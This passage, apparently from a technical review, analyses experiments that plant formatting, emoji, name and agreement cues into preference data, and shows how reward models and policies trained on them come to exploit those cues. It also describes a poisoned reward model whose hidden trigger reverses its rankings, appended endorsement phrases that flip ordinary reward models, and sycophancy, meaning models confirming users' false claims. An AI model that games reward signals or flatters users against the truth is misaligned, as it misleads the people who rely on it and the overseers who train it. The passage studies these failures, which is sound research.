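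Ordinary preference data include pairs in which the worse answer has the list, and these pairs would make a preference for lists somewhat harder to plant. Zhang and colleagues did not add their planted pairs to such data, so the doses they report are for a dataset with no counterexamples.

The win rate also doesn't show whether formatting can outweigh content, because the two versions have the same content. The closest evidence comes from GPT-4 as a judge, with no planted data. Two models were asked how long a shadow a 60-metre building casts with the sun 22° above the horizon, and both correctly answered about 148.5 metres. GPT-4 ranked the more rigorous answer first. After the researchers added formatting to the other answer and changed nothing else, GPT-4 ranked that one first. This is one of two selected examples, so it shows that such reversals occur but not how often. A reversed-cue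 test would have answered the question for the planted reward models, but the researchers did not run one.

### Where the starting preference for bold comes from

In the first row of the table, the reward model scored the bold version higher in 57.5% of test pairs, although no training pair contained bold type. Those training pairs could not directly teach it to prefer bold type, so the preference should come from either the starting weights or a side effect of training on the clean pairs. Llama-3-8B-it used bold type in 42.8% of its answers before any of these experiments. A reward model built from it keeps almost all of its parameters, so whatever pretraining and Meta's own tuning taught it about good-looking answers may carry over. A reward model that learns from the clean pairs to favour emphatic or well-organised prose may also score bold type higher.

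Zhang and colleagues conclude that deleting formatted pairs cannot guarantee a neutral reward model, and this holds under either explanation. But their evidence for an inherited preference is weak. A model with no preference would land at least as far from 50% as this one about 4% of the time. The win rate for lists was 51%, although Llama-3-8B-it used lists more often than bold type. When the researchers later trained another reward model, again after deleting all pairs with bold type or lists, its win rates were 49.0% for bold and 52.5% for lists. A reward model built from the pretrained version of Llama 3, without instruction tuning, would have helped distinguish inheritance from chance.

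### Best-of-n sampling and one round of DPO

Zhang and colleagues first used best-of-n sampling to test how these scores affect a policy's output. Llama-3-8B-it wrote up to 256 answers to each of 805 prompts from AlpacaEval, a standard test of chatbots, and to each of about 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Four reward models then chose among the answers. One was trained on the stripped data, and the others on that data with 1.40% bold pairs added, 1.40% list pairs added, or both patterns added. When the model trained on both patterns chose, the share of selected answers with bold type rose from 42.8% for a single sample to 51.9% for the largest number of samples, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

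These increases are modest, given how consistently the reward model favoured formatting in matched pairs. If each answer independently had a 42.8% chance of containing bold type, and the reward model always ranked bold answers first, then 99% of the answers selected from eight samples would contain it. Part of the gap exists because the policy never uses bold type on some prompts and nearly always does on others, and selection cannot change either kind. But the result also suggests that the bonus for bold was small compared with the other differences between answers. The bonus usually exists, given the 83% win rate, but it seldom decides which answer is selected in the best-of-n test.

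Formatting also increased when the reward model trained on the stripped data did the selecting, although its win rates were 57.5% and 51%. Reliance on formatting therefore cannot explain the whole increase. Long, thorough answers tend to contain lists, so a reward model that scores thorough answers higher will select more lists even if it doesn't reward the lists themselves. The effect of the planted pairs is the difference in this increase between the biased and stripped-data reward models. Zhang and colleagues report that adding biased pairs typically led to a larger increase.

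Offline DPO, which trained Llama-3-8B-it on the best and worst of five answers to each of 59,000 prompts, gave similar results. All four resulting policies used more bold type and lists than the starting model, including the policy whose reward model was trained on data stripped of formatting. The reward model trained with extra bold pairs produced a stronger shift towards bold, and the one trained with both patterns increased bold and lists more than the stripped-data model did.

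### Online training

Llama-3-8B-it already formats heavily, so for the online experiments the researchers switched to a version of Llama 3 that formats far less. This version was trained only on example answers, without preference training, and used bold type in 0.4% of its answers and lists in 27%. The researchers then trained it against the reward model with both planted patterns, using PPO, offline DPO on 60,000 prompts at once, and iterative (online) DPO on the same prompts in three rounds of 20,000.

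The table also includes two policies that other groups trained from the same starting model, using reward models trained on larger sets of ordinary preference data. The last column gives each policy's win rate against reference answers on AlpacaEval 2, as judged by GPT-4 and corrected for answer length.

| Policy | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
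| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO, planted reward model | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| Iterative DPO, planted reward model | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO, planted reward model | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |
| Iterative DPO by another group, ordinary data | 41.5% | 48.7% | 31.3% |
| PPO by another group, ordinary data | 7.9% | 57.4% | 33.4% |

Iterative DPO with the planted reward model raised the rate of bold type to more than six times that of offline DPO, using the same number of queries to the reward model. PPO raised it nearly as much. For lists, PPO ended only two points above offline DPO, a difference that sampling error could explain. Online training therefore had an advantage on both patterns with iterative DPO, but only on bold type with PPO.

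The difference is partly due to where the training pairs come from. In a single pass, all answers come from the starting policy. If 0.4% of answers contain bold type, five samples include a bold one for fewer than 2% of prompts, and the training pairs for the other 98% contain no evidence that bold type is rewarded. After one pass has raised the rate to about 4%, five new samples include a bold answer for roughly 19% of prompts. Each round therefore produces more bold answers for the next round to train on, which can reinforce the habit more strongly. New pairs also restore the gradient, because DPO stops learning from a pair once it separates the two answers confidently, and answers from the current policy contain differences it has not yet fitted.

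Zhang and colleagues' curves support this explanation. After the first round of iterative DPO, on 20,000 prompts, the policy used about as much formatting as it did after offline DPO on 60,000. Sampling new answers from the updated policy increased formatting a great deal, far more than tripling the number of answers from the old policy did.

A second cause is a weaker restraint on the policy. In each round, the researchers reset the reference model, which DPO uses to measure the KL penalty, to the previous round's policy. Under the exact solution from the previous section, one round multiplies the odds of a feature by e^(b/β), where b is the reward model's bonus for it. Three rounds with a reset after each multiply the odds by e^(3b/β), the same as a single round with β a third as large. PPO started with a KL coefficient of 0.01, a tenth of the value in the DPO runs. The comparison therefore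 fixes the number of reward queries but not how far the policy can move from the initial model, and an offline run with a smaller β would probably show some of the extra exploitation.

The last two rows weaken the causal claim about planted data. A policy trained with ordinary data reached 41.5% bold type from the same start, more than any of the planted runs. Zhang and colleagues ran no online training against their stripped-data reward model, so it is unclear how much of the rise to 26.9% came from the 1,500 planted pairs. The offline and best-of-n results include that control, so they are better evidence that planting matters, though they measure smaller effects.

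A developer would not have spotted the problem from the benchmark scores. Iterative DPO with the planted reward model tripled the AlpacaEval 2 win rate, finished slightly above the published iterative run, and raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76.9% to 80.5%. But the AlpacaEval judge tends to favour formatted answers, and the length correction does not adjust for that, so some of the apparent improvement may come from the exploitation itself.

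### Deleting the formatted pairs

The obvious remedy is to remove every training pair that contains the feature. The 2025 version tests this on a base dataset with its natural formatting and no planted pairs. The researchers trained one reward model on the full dataset and another on only the pairs in which neither answer had bold type or a list. They tested both on RewardBench, a collection of pairs in which one answer is known to be better. They left out test pairs in which only one answer had bold type or a list, to keep formatting from influencing the result.

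| Training data | Win rate of bold | Win rate of lists | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |

In the first row, a reward model trained on natural UltraFeedback data favoured lists in 92.5% of matched pairs, a higher rate than any of the planted doses produced, although lists are only somewhat more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones. If the formatting of the two answers were independent, the UltraFeedback figures would correspond to a cue strength of about 0.3 for lists and 0.2 for bold. A weak cue can produce a high win rate because even a small bonus decides a matched pair, and because lists tend to appear in longer, more thorough answers, which the labels also reward.

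Deletion removed the preference in matched pairs, but it also discarded 57% of the training pairs, mostly because lists are so common, and accuracy fell by about four to eight points in every category. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to the smaller dataset. They did not train a comparison reward model after deleting a random 57% of pairs, so the loss might also come from the kind of pairs that were deleted. Lists often appear in answers to longer and more complicated questions, and a reward model trained without them may judge answers to such questions less accurately.

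Even if deletion did no other harm, it would work only for features that someone has thought to search for. Every best-of-n and offline DPO run with the reward model trained on the stripped data still ended with more bold type and more lists than it began with. The researchers therefore call for methods that separate format from quality during training. They tried one with two output scores, which is a repair to the reward model itself.

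### A poisoned reward model with normal accuracy

Some planted features come from attackers, who alter part of the training data so that a hidden cue reverses the model's rankings whenever it appears. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) compares one such model with three ordinary reward models. The altered model has seven billion parameters and was trained and publicly released by others, who had altered 10% of its training examples. Two of the ordinary models came from the Skywork series, which ranks near the top of public reward-model tests, and the third, Beaver-7B, had been trained for safety.

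Each model ranked 2,312 pairs from a set of human judgements about harmlessness. For every pair it ranked correctly, the researchers then tried to reverse the ranking without changing what the answers said. In one test, another language model reworded the parts of both answers to which the score was most sensitive. In the other, the researchers appended a warning to the better answer and an endorsement, such as "This response is helpful and safe for general users," to the worse one. The final column gives accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broader benchmark.

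| Reward model | Accuracy on harmlessness pairs | Reversed by rewording | Reversed by appended phrases | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 8B | 61.9% | 41.0% | 36.0% | 87.0% |
| Skywork, 4B | 63.8% | 37.8% | 33.1% | 83.0% |
| Beaver, 7B | 53.0% | 53.2% | 76.0% | 27.8% |
| Poisoned, 7B | 73.9% | 30.7% | 26.6% | 41.8% |

On these pairs, the poisoned model was the most accurate of the four and the hardest to mislead with ordinary changes. The order was the same on a second dataset, which tests whether a model prefers truthful answers: the poisoned model was right on 63.6% of pairs and the others on at most 28.4%. But when the hidden cue was present, the poisoned model reversed 92.5% of its correct rankings on the harmlessness pairs and 96.9% on the truthfulness pairs.

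The comparison shows that accuracy on ordinary test pairs is little help in detecting a planted cue that those pairs do not contain. It doesn't show that poisoning improves a reward model, since the four models also differ in training data, and the poisoned model was far behind both Skywork models on RewardBench 2. Zhang and colleagues' matched pairs worked because the researchers knew which feature to vary.

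The appended phrases also affect reward models that nobody has poisoned. About a third of the Skywork models' correct rankings reversed when the worse answer carried an endorsement and the better one a warning. This figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried up to five combinations of phrases on each pair and counted a reversal if any of them worked. A lower score may also be reasonable if the reward model treats the warning as part of the answer. The researchers did not train a policy against any of the reward models.

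### Emojis, signatures and other insertions

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 inserted different features into real answers and trained the policy with DPO, without a separate reward model.

In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues used pairs of one safe and one unsafe answer, with the safe answer always chosen. They spread small blue diamond emojis through both answers, using two different numbers from zero to eight. The safe answer received the larger number with probability 95%, and otherwise a coin toss decided, so it had more diamonds in 97.5% of the 5,000 training pairs. Having more diamonds therefore has a cue strength of ln 39, or 3.7, and a coverage of 100%. The mere presence of diamonds has a coverage of only 22%, since both answers contain some unless the smaller number is zero.

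The researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on these pairs and tested it on 1,023 new ones with the cue reversed, so that the safe answer nearly always had fewer diamonds. Even after they added 500 randomly selected ties, which are pairs whose answers differ only in the diamonds, the model scored the safe answer higher only 59.3% of the time. Safety alone decides every label in these data, so a model that recognised safety reliably would not need the diamonds. The result therefore suggests that a one-billion-parameter model recognises safety imperfectly and relies on the diamonds as the clearer signal, as the linear theory predicts for a noisy measure of quality.

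The second study, *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026), put the bias in the annotators' votes instead of inserting the feature according to the label. It ended every UltraFeedback answer with a signature, using first names that signal a gender and a race, taken from published lists used in discrimination research. Sixty simulated annotators then voted on the pairs according to the Bradley-Terry formula, each adding a personal bonus for names coded as female and another for names coded as black. The average bonus was about 1.0 for each attribute. For the race-coded names, one group of 20 annotators had the opposite bias, so the votes partly cancelled. Among pairs that differed only in the name, the answer with the favoured name won about two times in three (log-odds of 0.70).

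DPO turned a preference that decides two votes in three into a nearly fixed choice of names. The starting policies signed with each group of names about equally often. After DPO, the probability of a female-coded name rose from 0.50 to 0.96 in a 0.5-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.97 in an 8-billion-parameter model. The probability of a black-coded name rose from 0.52 to 0.99 in both. The reported 95% intervals over three training runs were about one percentage point or less either way.

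The KL penalty helps explain why names were so easy to exploit. The policy signs every answer, so it constantly tries both kinds of name, and moving from an even split to always using one kind adds at most ln 2, or 0.69, to the KL divergence per answer. For the Llama 3 model that used bold type in 0.4% of its answers, using it every time would add about 5.6.

Ferrara and colleagues also trained on a dataset with 227 human annotators, who favoured answers with Markdown formatting at log-odds of 0.98, nearly as strong as the planted preference for names. DPO barely changed how often the policies used Markdown at a given answer length, although it made answers much longer. The rate went from 58.3% to 61.8% for the smaller policy, with an uncertainty of 5.3 points, and from 56.0% to 56.7% for the larger one. The strengths of the two preferences are not directly comparable. The planted bonus for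 a name doesn't depend on the answer's content, whereas people may vote for formatted answers because those answers are also better or longer. A model can then fit most of the votes without giving Markdown itself a large bonus.

The trained policy did come to rely somewhat on Markdown. Its implied reward predicted held-out votes about seven percentage points better on pairs where only one answer had Markdown than on other pairs. The preference showed up in its scores but hardly at all in its answers.

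| Study | Inserted feature | Cue strength | Coverage | Model trained | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Bold type | No finite value | 0.7% | Reward model, 8B | Matched-pair win rate 57.5% → 88% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Lists | No finite value | 0.7% | Reward model, 8B | Matched-pair win rate 51% → 77.5% |
| Moya and colleagues | More emojis | 3.7 | 100% | Policy, 1B | 59.3% correct with cue reversed, after 500 random ties |
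| Ferrara and colleagues | Female-coded name | About 1.0 | About 50% if names are independent | Policies, 0.5B and 8B | Frequency 50% → 96%, 47% → 97% |
| Ferrara and colleagues | Black-coded name | 0.70 | About 50% if names are independent | Policies, 0.5B and 8B | Frequency 52% → 99% in both |

The studies measure different outcomes, so the table can't be used to rank them by effect. It does show that neither cue strength nor coverage alone predicts the outcome. Bold type had the strongest possible cue and almost no coverage, but the reward model still learned it. The race-coded names had a weaker cue than the gender-coded ones but reached a higher frequency. The tests with a fixed opening phrase, "Sure, here is the response:", fall between these extremes, with a tenth of pairs altered in one design and most pairs altered in another.

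The method of planting also varies, and it may matter as much as the dose. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) alters part of the preference data in a complete training pipeline to give the model a chosen quirk. The alterations are meant to approximate data that had been consistent with the quirk from the start. The paper compares four techniques: flipping labels, rewriting answers in place, adding pairs from outside, and generating new pairs. Zhang and colleagues added pairs from outside, and Moya and colleagues rewrote answers in place. Flipping labels adds no new text, but it makes some labels wrong about quality, so a model trained that way may lose accuracy for reasons unrelated to the feature. The paper studies how to find such quirks by examining a model's internals, and its main conclusion is that success depends strongly on how training introduced the quirk.

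All of these experiments used small models. The names became almost certain to appear at both half a billion and eight billion parameters, so there is no sign that size protects a model within that range. Zhang and colleagues note that they lacked the resources to repeat their online runs with a 70-billion-parameter model.

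## Agreement and length as the planted feature

Agreement with the user and answer length are standard examples of features a reward model may wrongly reward, but they are much harder to plant cleanly than a phrase. An experimenter can delete bold type from an answer, or swap one first name for another, without changing anything else, but can't change agreement or length in isolation.

### Why neither feature is a simple insertion

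Whether an answer agrees with the user depends on what the user said. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" agrees with a user who guessed Canberra and corrects one who guessed Sydney. Agreement is therefore not an artifact in Liu and colleagues' causal graph, where artifacts depend only on the two answers.

Honest agreement and flattery can use the same words, so reading the prompt along with the answer is still not enough to tell them apart. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* defines sycophancy as an answer that endorses a false belief conveyed in the user's message. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same distinction in data for training a sycophancy detector. In each example, a professor asserts a belief and asks the assistant for its view. In 29% of the honest examples, the assistant agrees because the professor is right, and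 a detector that had learned only to spot agreement would mislabel those as sycophantic.

One practical advantage of agreement is that an experimenter can measure reliance on it without editing any answer. The experimenter keeps two answers fixed, changes the guess in the prompt, and checks whether the difference between the answers' scores changes.

Balancing the data by opinion does not remove an agreement cue. If half the users believe a claim, half deny it, and the preferred answer is always the one that agrees with the user, then each side of the claim is preferred equally often, but agreement still predicts the preferred answer in every case.

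Length is a property of the answer alone, but nobody can change it and hold everything else fixed. Wang and colleagues point out that it is very hard to turn a response of length 100 into the response that would have existed at length 50. Cutting an answer removes explanations, examples or caveats, and some of these may be what made it good. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) adds that people often rate thorough answers above brief ones and sometimes ask for more detail, so a reward model may be right to give length some weight. Length may well not be spurious under the definition used by Lamparth and colleagues, who call a feature spurious only if it does not help predict the true reward once one knows the prompt and the other listed features.

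The experimenter also cannot control coverage, which is close to 100% in any dataset because two answers rarely have exactly the same length. A planted length cue adds to whatever link between length and preference the data already contain, whereas a planted phrase starts from a cue strength of zero.

### "Yes, you are right"

To plant agreement, Wang and colleagues built 1,727 examples from questions in an earlier study of sycophancy. In each one, the user asks a question and adds "I think the answer is [correct answer] but I'm really not sure". The phrase "Yes, you are right." opens the chosen answer in 80% of pairs and the rejected answer in the other 20%. This is design (a) from the first section.

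The researchers first trained the Llama-3 8B base model to imitate the chosen answers. They added data from Anthropic's public HH-RLHF collection because 1,727 examples are too few on their own. They then trained a reward model on the pairs, and finally trained the policy against it with PPO for two epochs, with an initial KL coefficient of 0.01. The policy wrote 50 answers to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.67% of test prompts, averaged over three PPO runs.

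The phrase had become almost universal. Its average frequency across all answers must be at least 92.67%, and if it was the same on every prompt, it was 99.85%. (The paper's text also describes a looser count, of prompts on which any of the 50 answers has the phrase, but the results table reports the strict one.)

It is less clear how much of this came from the reward model. The starting policy already tended to use the phrase, but Wang and colleagues do not report how often. If it did so in 80% of its answers, the same rate as in the chosen answers, it would have scored 0.8^50, or about 0.001%, on the strict measure. The score would then have risen to 92.67% while the frequency of the phrase rose only from 80% to nearly 100%. The reward model did make a difference, because two regularised versions, which a later section covers, ended at 19.78% and 62.64% from the same starting policy. But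 without a figure for the starting policy, it is impossible to tell how much of the habit PPO added and how much imitation had already created.

The more serious problem is that the user's guess is always correct, so a policy that always said "Yes, you are right" would be telling the truth. The phrase is also not a reliable sign of agreement in these data. If the rejected answers are the wrong ones, as the design implies, then in 20% of pairs the phrase opens an answer that contradicts the user.

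The same assumption gives the data a second, stronger cue. Every chosen answer matches the user's guess and every rejected answer conflicts with it, with or without the phrase. Matching the guess predicts the label in 100% of pairs, compared with 80% for the phrase. The reward model may have learned to favour whatever the user suggests, which would be real sycophancy, but the test counted only the phrase. To distinguish sycophancy from a preference for the phrase, the researchers would have needed test prompts with wrong guesses.

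Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, planted the same phrase in HelpSteer3, a larger set of real human judgements. They altered 20%, 40% or 80% of the pairs. Within the altered pairs, the phrase appeared in the chosen answer with probability 30%, 50% or 70%, and in the rejected answer with the remaining probability. At 70%, the cue strength is 0.85 if exactly one answer in each altered pair has the phrase, or 1.69 if the researchers decided on each insertion independently.

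They then ran a reversed-cue test on the reward model they had built from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the accuracy of an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model when every rejected answer opens with the phrase, minus its accuracy on clean pairs, in percentage points.

| Share of pairs altered | Phrase on chosen answer 30% of the time | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +5.5 | −0.8 | −2.1 |
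| 40% | +2.9 | −2.2 | −1.8 |
| 80% | +8.4 | −1.0 | −6.7 |

As expected, the phrase helped the model reject answers when it had mostly marked rejected answers in training, and lowered accuracy when it had mostly marked chosen ones. But accuracy on the clean pairs varied between 82.3% and 87.0% across the nine settings, so gaps of one or two points mean little. Only the largest dose produced a clear loss, and even then the model ranked 79.7% of the reversed pairs correctly. The phrase affected the scores but seldom outweighed the rest of the answer.

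HelpSteer3 prompts are general requests, and Li and colleagues inserted the phrase whether or not the user had claimed anything. Their test is a good dose experiment on a stock phrase, but it provides even weaker evidence about deference than Wang and colleagues' test, in which the user at least offers a guess.

### When the user is wrong

The next step is to train on users who are right and test on users who are wrong. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports a version of this experiment without a reward model. Its training prompts ask for the greatest common divisor of two numbers and include the user's solution, which is always correct. The researchers fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter Gemma model to praise the user, confirm the solution, and then work through the problem step by step. They measured how often the model confirmed incorrect solutions and describe this sycophancy as a side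 effect of training only on correct ones. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), which uses similar data from Azarbal and colleagues, also reports that a model trained this way confirms wrong answers at test time.

These results make the second reading of Wang and colleagues' experiment more plausible. If users are always correct in the training data, nothing discourages the model from confirming whatever they propose, and confirming is easier than checking. In the Gemma data the confirmation also comes before the working, so the model agrees before doing the sum. But both studies used supervised imitation, in which the model sees only the agreeing answer. They therefore do not show how strongly a reward model would learn to reward agreement, or how far PPO would push a policy towards it.

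Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, put the payment for agreement directly into the reward. Their policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, saw a one-digit addition with a user's proposed sum and had to state whether the sum was correct. A fixed rule took the place of a reward model:

- Rejecting a wrong sum earned 1 point, and rejecting a correct sum earned nothing.
- Accepting a wrong sum earned s points, where s varied between 0.5 and 1.5 from one example to the next.
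- Accepting a correct sum earned 1 or s, whichever was larger.

The policy accepted wrong sums 47.4% of the time before training and 47.9% after PPO, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points over nine runs. If s is spread evenly over its range, accepting a wrong sum earns 1 point on average, the same as rejecting it, so the reward gave PPO no reason to change how often the policy accepted wrong sums. The small change therefore doesn't show that rewarding sycophancy does little harm.

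When the training prompts stated the reward for agreement and the test prompts set it to zero, false agreement fell to 21.6% on average, although three of the nine runs stayed close to their starting rates. The experiment shows that PPO does not create false agreement when it and correction receive equal reward. Testing exploitation would require a higher reward for false agreement, and Harris and colleagues did not run that test separately.

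The largest change in false agreement came from data with almost no examples of it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied the DPO stage of OLMo 3, an openly documented seven-billion-parameter model. In half of the preference pairs, a large model (Qwen3-32B) wrote every chosen answer and a small one (Qwen3-0.6B) wrote every rejected answer. The researchers asked each model 1,000 multiple-choice questions it could answer correctly, then had the user object, using 11 objections of varying force. The sycophancy rate is the share of cases in which the model switched to a wrong answer.

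The rate was 12% before DPO and 32% after it. Training on only the pairs from the two Qwen models brought it to 35%. When the researchers swapped the labels on those same pairs, so that the small model's answers became the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6%. Only the labels differed between these two runs, so they caused the difference.

But the labels did not visibly track agreement. Only 4% of the examples in the full dataset have more than one turn, and a text search found 11 in which the user corrects a fact. In those, the user typically asks the model to update something it had missed, and both answers comply. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one on the same test. Blank and colleagues argue that DPO pushes the student towards whatever distinguishes the two authors, including habits that never appear in the training texts.

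The researchers reason from DPO's implied reward. If one model writes all the chosen answers and another writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is the log of the ratio of the probabilities the two models assign to an answer. For sycophancy, they approximate this by the log of the ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates, here ln 22.5, or 3.1. In this report's terms, a dataset of such pushback conversations would have given agreement a cue strength of at least 3.1. The actual dataset had almost no coverage of agreement, yet the student behaved as if it had learned the cue.

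Across 15 students trained on answers from different pairs of models, this logarithm explained 76% of the variation in the students' sycophancy. Differences in model quality could also explain the correlation, because larger and more capable models tend to be more sycophantic, so a pair with a large gap in sycophancy usually has a large gap in quality too. Swapping the labels also taught the student to prefer worse answers, and a student trained towards the habits of a 0.6-billion-parameter model may hold on to its first answer for reasons unrelated to honesty. Using pairs of models with equal ability but different sycophancy would separate the two explanations.

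Two further results suggest that the contrast between chosen and rejected answers is what raises sycophancy. Six other preference-training methods raised it at least as much as DPO did, while training the model only to imitate the chosen answers raised it less than half as much. A developer who searched the data for flattery would find nothing to delete, and removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious examples had only a weak effect.

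### Reward models that already side with mistaken users

Nobody planted a preference for agreement in the reward models released by companies and laboratories, but tests in which the user guesses wrongly show that many have one. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses prompts in which the user asks a question and suggests an answer. Among the questions on which a reward model initially ranked the answers correctly, the table gives the share on which it switched to preferring the user's wrong suggestion.

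| Reward model | School mathematics (GSM8K) | General knowledge (MMLU) | PlausibleQA | BigBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 86.9% | 55.3% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 59.6% | 34.6% | 33.6% | 54.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 25.2% | 21.9% | 19.5% | 36.5% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 75.6% | 50.0% | 26.5% | 55.4% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 51.0% | 23.9% | 11.7% | 30.5% |

Four of the five models gave way most often on mathematics, where checking an answer takes several steps and a reward model is least likely to be sure. This fits the linear theory, in which a model relies more on a cue when it measures quality poorly. The larger Skywork-Qwen model gave way less often than the smaller one on every benchmark, though a single pair of models is weak evidence for an effect of size.

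*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* connects such scores to a policy's answers. Its prompts use the same sentence as Wang and colleagues' data, "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", except that X is wrong. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the answers endorsing the error scored higher on average.

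They then split the prompts by the sign of this gap and applied best-of-n sampling with a different policy. Sycophancy rose with n where the reward model favoured agreement and fell where it favoured correction. The sign of the gap on one model's answers therefore predicted whether optimisation would make another model more or less sycophantic. On the 60% to 70% of prompts where these reward models did not favour agreement, optimising against them should therefore make the policy more truthful.

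The researchers conjecture that the gap arises because annotators who write their own prompts may share the misconceptions in them, and would then prefer answers that repeat those misconceptions. If so, data from annotators who judge other people's prompts should show a smaller gap, but the researchers did not test this.

No one seems to have run the direct experiment yet, which would create preference pairs that reward agreement with false claims at a known rate, train a reward model on them, and train a policy against that reward model. It would not require false labels, because the experimenter could keep the correct answer as the chosen one and vary how often the user's guess is right. If the guess is right in 80% of prompts, the agreeing answer wins 80% of pairs, and the other 20% are counterexamples in which the correction wins. Wang and colleagues' data correspond to the 100% case,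 which has no counterexamples.

### Setting a length cue

If the longer answer wins 80% of pairs, a model that only counts words is right 80% of the time, and length is as strong a cue as the one in design (a). The cue is weaker in natural data. Liu and colleagues trained on a widely used mixture of about 700,000 pairs from eight public sources, and the chosen answer is longer in about 60% of them. That gives a cue strength of 0.41, and counting words can lower the average loss only to 0.67, compared with 0.50 in design (a).

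An experimenter can strengthen the length cue by relabelling or resampling pairs that the shorter answer won. Relabelling switches the label in some of these pairs, so that the longer answer becomes the chosen one. Resampling discards some of these pairs and leaves all labels unchanged. To weaken the cue, the experimenter does the same to pairs that the longer answer won. The table shows how many pairs each method relabels or discards, starting from 700,000 pairs, of which the longer answer wins 60%.

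| Longer answer wins | Cue strength | Labels switched by relabelling | Pairs discarded by resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 70,000 (10%) | 140,000 (20%) |
| 60% (unaltered) | 0.41 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 140,000 (20%) | 175,000 (25%) |
| 95% | 2.94 | 245,000 (35%) | 258,000 (37%) |

Relabelling and resampling can both produce data in which the longer answer is preferred in 80% of pairs, but still teach a reward model different things. Suppose the original labels always picked the better answer. To reach 80% by relabelling, the experimenter switches half of the labels in pairs where the shorter answer is better. In those pairs, the label is now equally likely to favour the better answer or the longer one, so the data look as if the judge cared about quality and length equally. To fit these data well, a reward model has to give length a large weight, however accurately it measures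 quality.

After resampling, every label still agrees with quality, so a reward model that measured quality perfectly would not need length to predict the labels. Any reliance on length comes from the model's errors in measuring quality. Resampling therefore imitates a dataset in which better answers happen to be longer, whereas relabelling imitates a judge who is swayed by length. Discarding pairs in which the shorter answer won also changes the mix of prompts, because short answers probably win more often on simple questions.

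The best bonus for a phrase equals the cue strength, but no single bonus works for length if the reward model scores each answer separately. If answers have 100, 200 and 300 words, and the longer one wins 80% of the time in every comparison, the 200-word answer must score 1.39 higher than the 100-word answer, and the 300-word answer must score 1.39 higher than the 200-word answer. The 300-word answer then scores 2.78 higher than the 100-word answer, which implies that it wins 94% of the time instead of 80%. The fitted model has to compromise between these win rates. Only a pairwise model, which reads both answers together, could represent the 80% rule exactly.

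If the score keeps rising with length, the policy can keep gaining by writing longer answers, whereas a phrase earns its bonus only once per answer and can appear in at most 100% of answers. Suppose the score rises by 0.2 points for every 100 words, and the lengths of the starting policy's answers to a prompt are roughly bell-shaped, with a mean of 300 words and a standard deviation of 100. The reweighting formula from the theory section gives an increase in average length equal to the bonus per word times the variance, divided by β. The increase is 20 words at β = 1 and 200 words at β = 0.1. Because it grows with the variance, answers lengthen faster when the starting policy's lengths are more spread out.

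### Length as the whole reward

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) used only length as the reward. PPO against this reward reproduced most of the improvement that ordinary RLHF gave over the starting model, even though the reward contained no information about quality. Wang and colleagues summarise the wider finding of that work by saying that length often overshadows the other features that reward models pick up.

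The experiment shows that a policy can easily exploit length when no other reward signal competes with it, and that a benchmark gain is weak evidence that a reward model has learned anything besides length. The gain may be an illusion if the evaluation's judge also favors longer answers, but some of it was real if longer answers were more helpful for those prompts. The models are now several generations old, and a stronger starting policy that already writes full answers would probably gain less from writing more.

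### How recent studies treat length

Few recent studies seem to set the correlation between length and the label themselves. Research groups that plant phrases tend not to alter length. Wang and colleagues, who set the rate of "Yes, you are right." at 80%, used ordinary preferences from the public Alpaca data for their length experiment. Li and colleagues planted the agreement phrase, bold type and lists but, like Wang and colleagues, tested length on natural data. Moya and colleagues used hotel details and emojis, not length, in their language-model tests. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) resamples pairs by length, but to make the data more balanced, which is the opposite of planting.

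Results from data without a planted feature are hard to interpret because the strength of the cue is unknown. Li and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on about 80,000 pairs in which the chosen texts were shorter on average than the rejected ones, 623 tokens against 707. On a separate benchmark, its scores still correlated with answer length at 0.53. They conclude that the Bradley-Terry objective itself tends to produce a preference for longer answers, even when the training data do not favour them.

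The data could still have contained a length cue despite these averages. If the longer answer won 60% of pairs by a margin of 100 tokens and lost the other 40% by a margin of 361, the chosen texts would be 84 tokens shorter on average, which is the gap Li and colleagues report. Always picking the longer answer would still be right 60% of the time, as in Liu and colleagues' mixture. The correlation on the benchmark also does not measure reliance on length, since longer answers there may simply be better. Reporting the share of pairs that the longer answer wins, alongside the average lengths, would show whether the data had a length cue. Measuring reliance requires answers that differ in length and as little else as possible, which researchers now produce by having a language model rewrite them.

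## Repairs that change the training pairs

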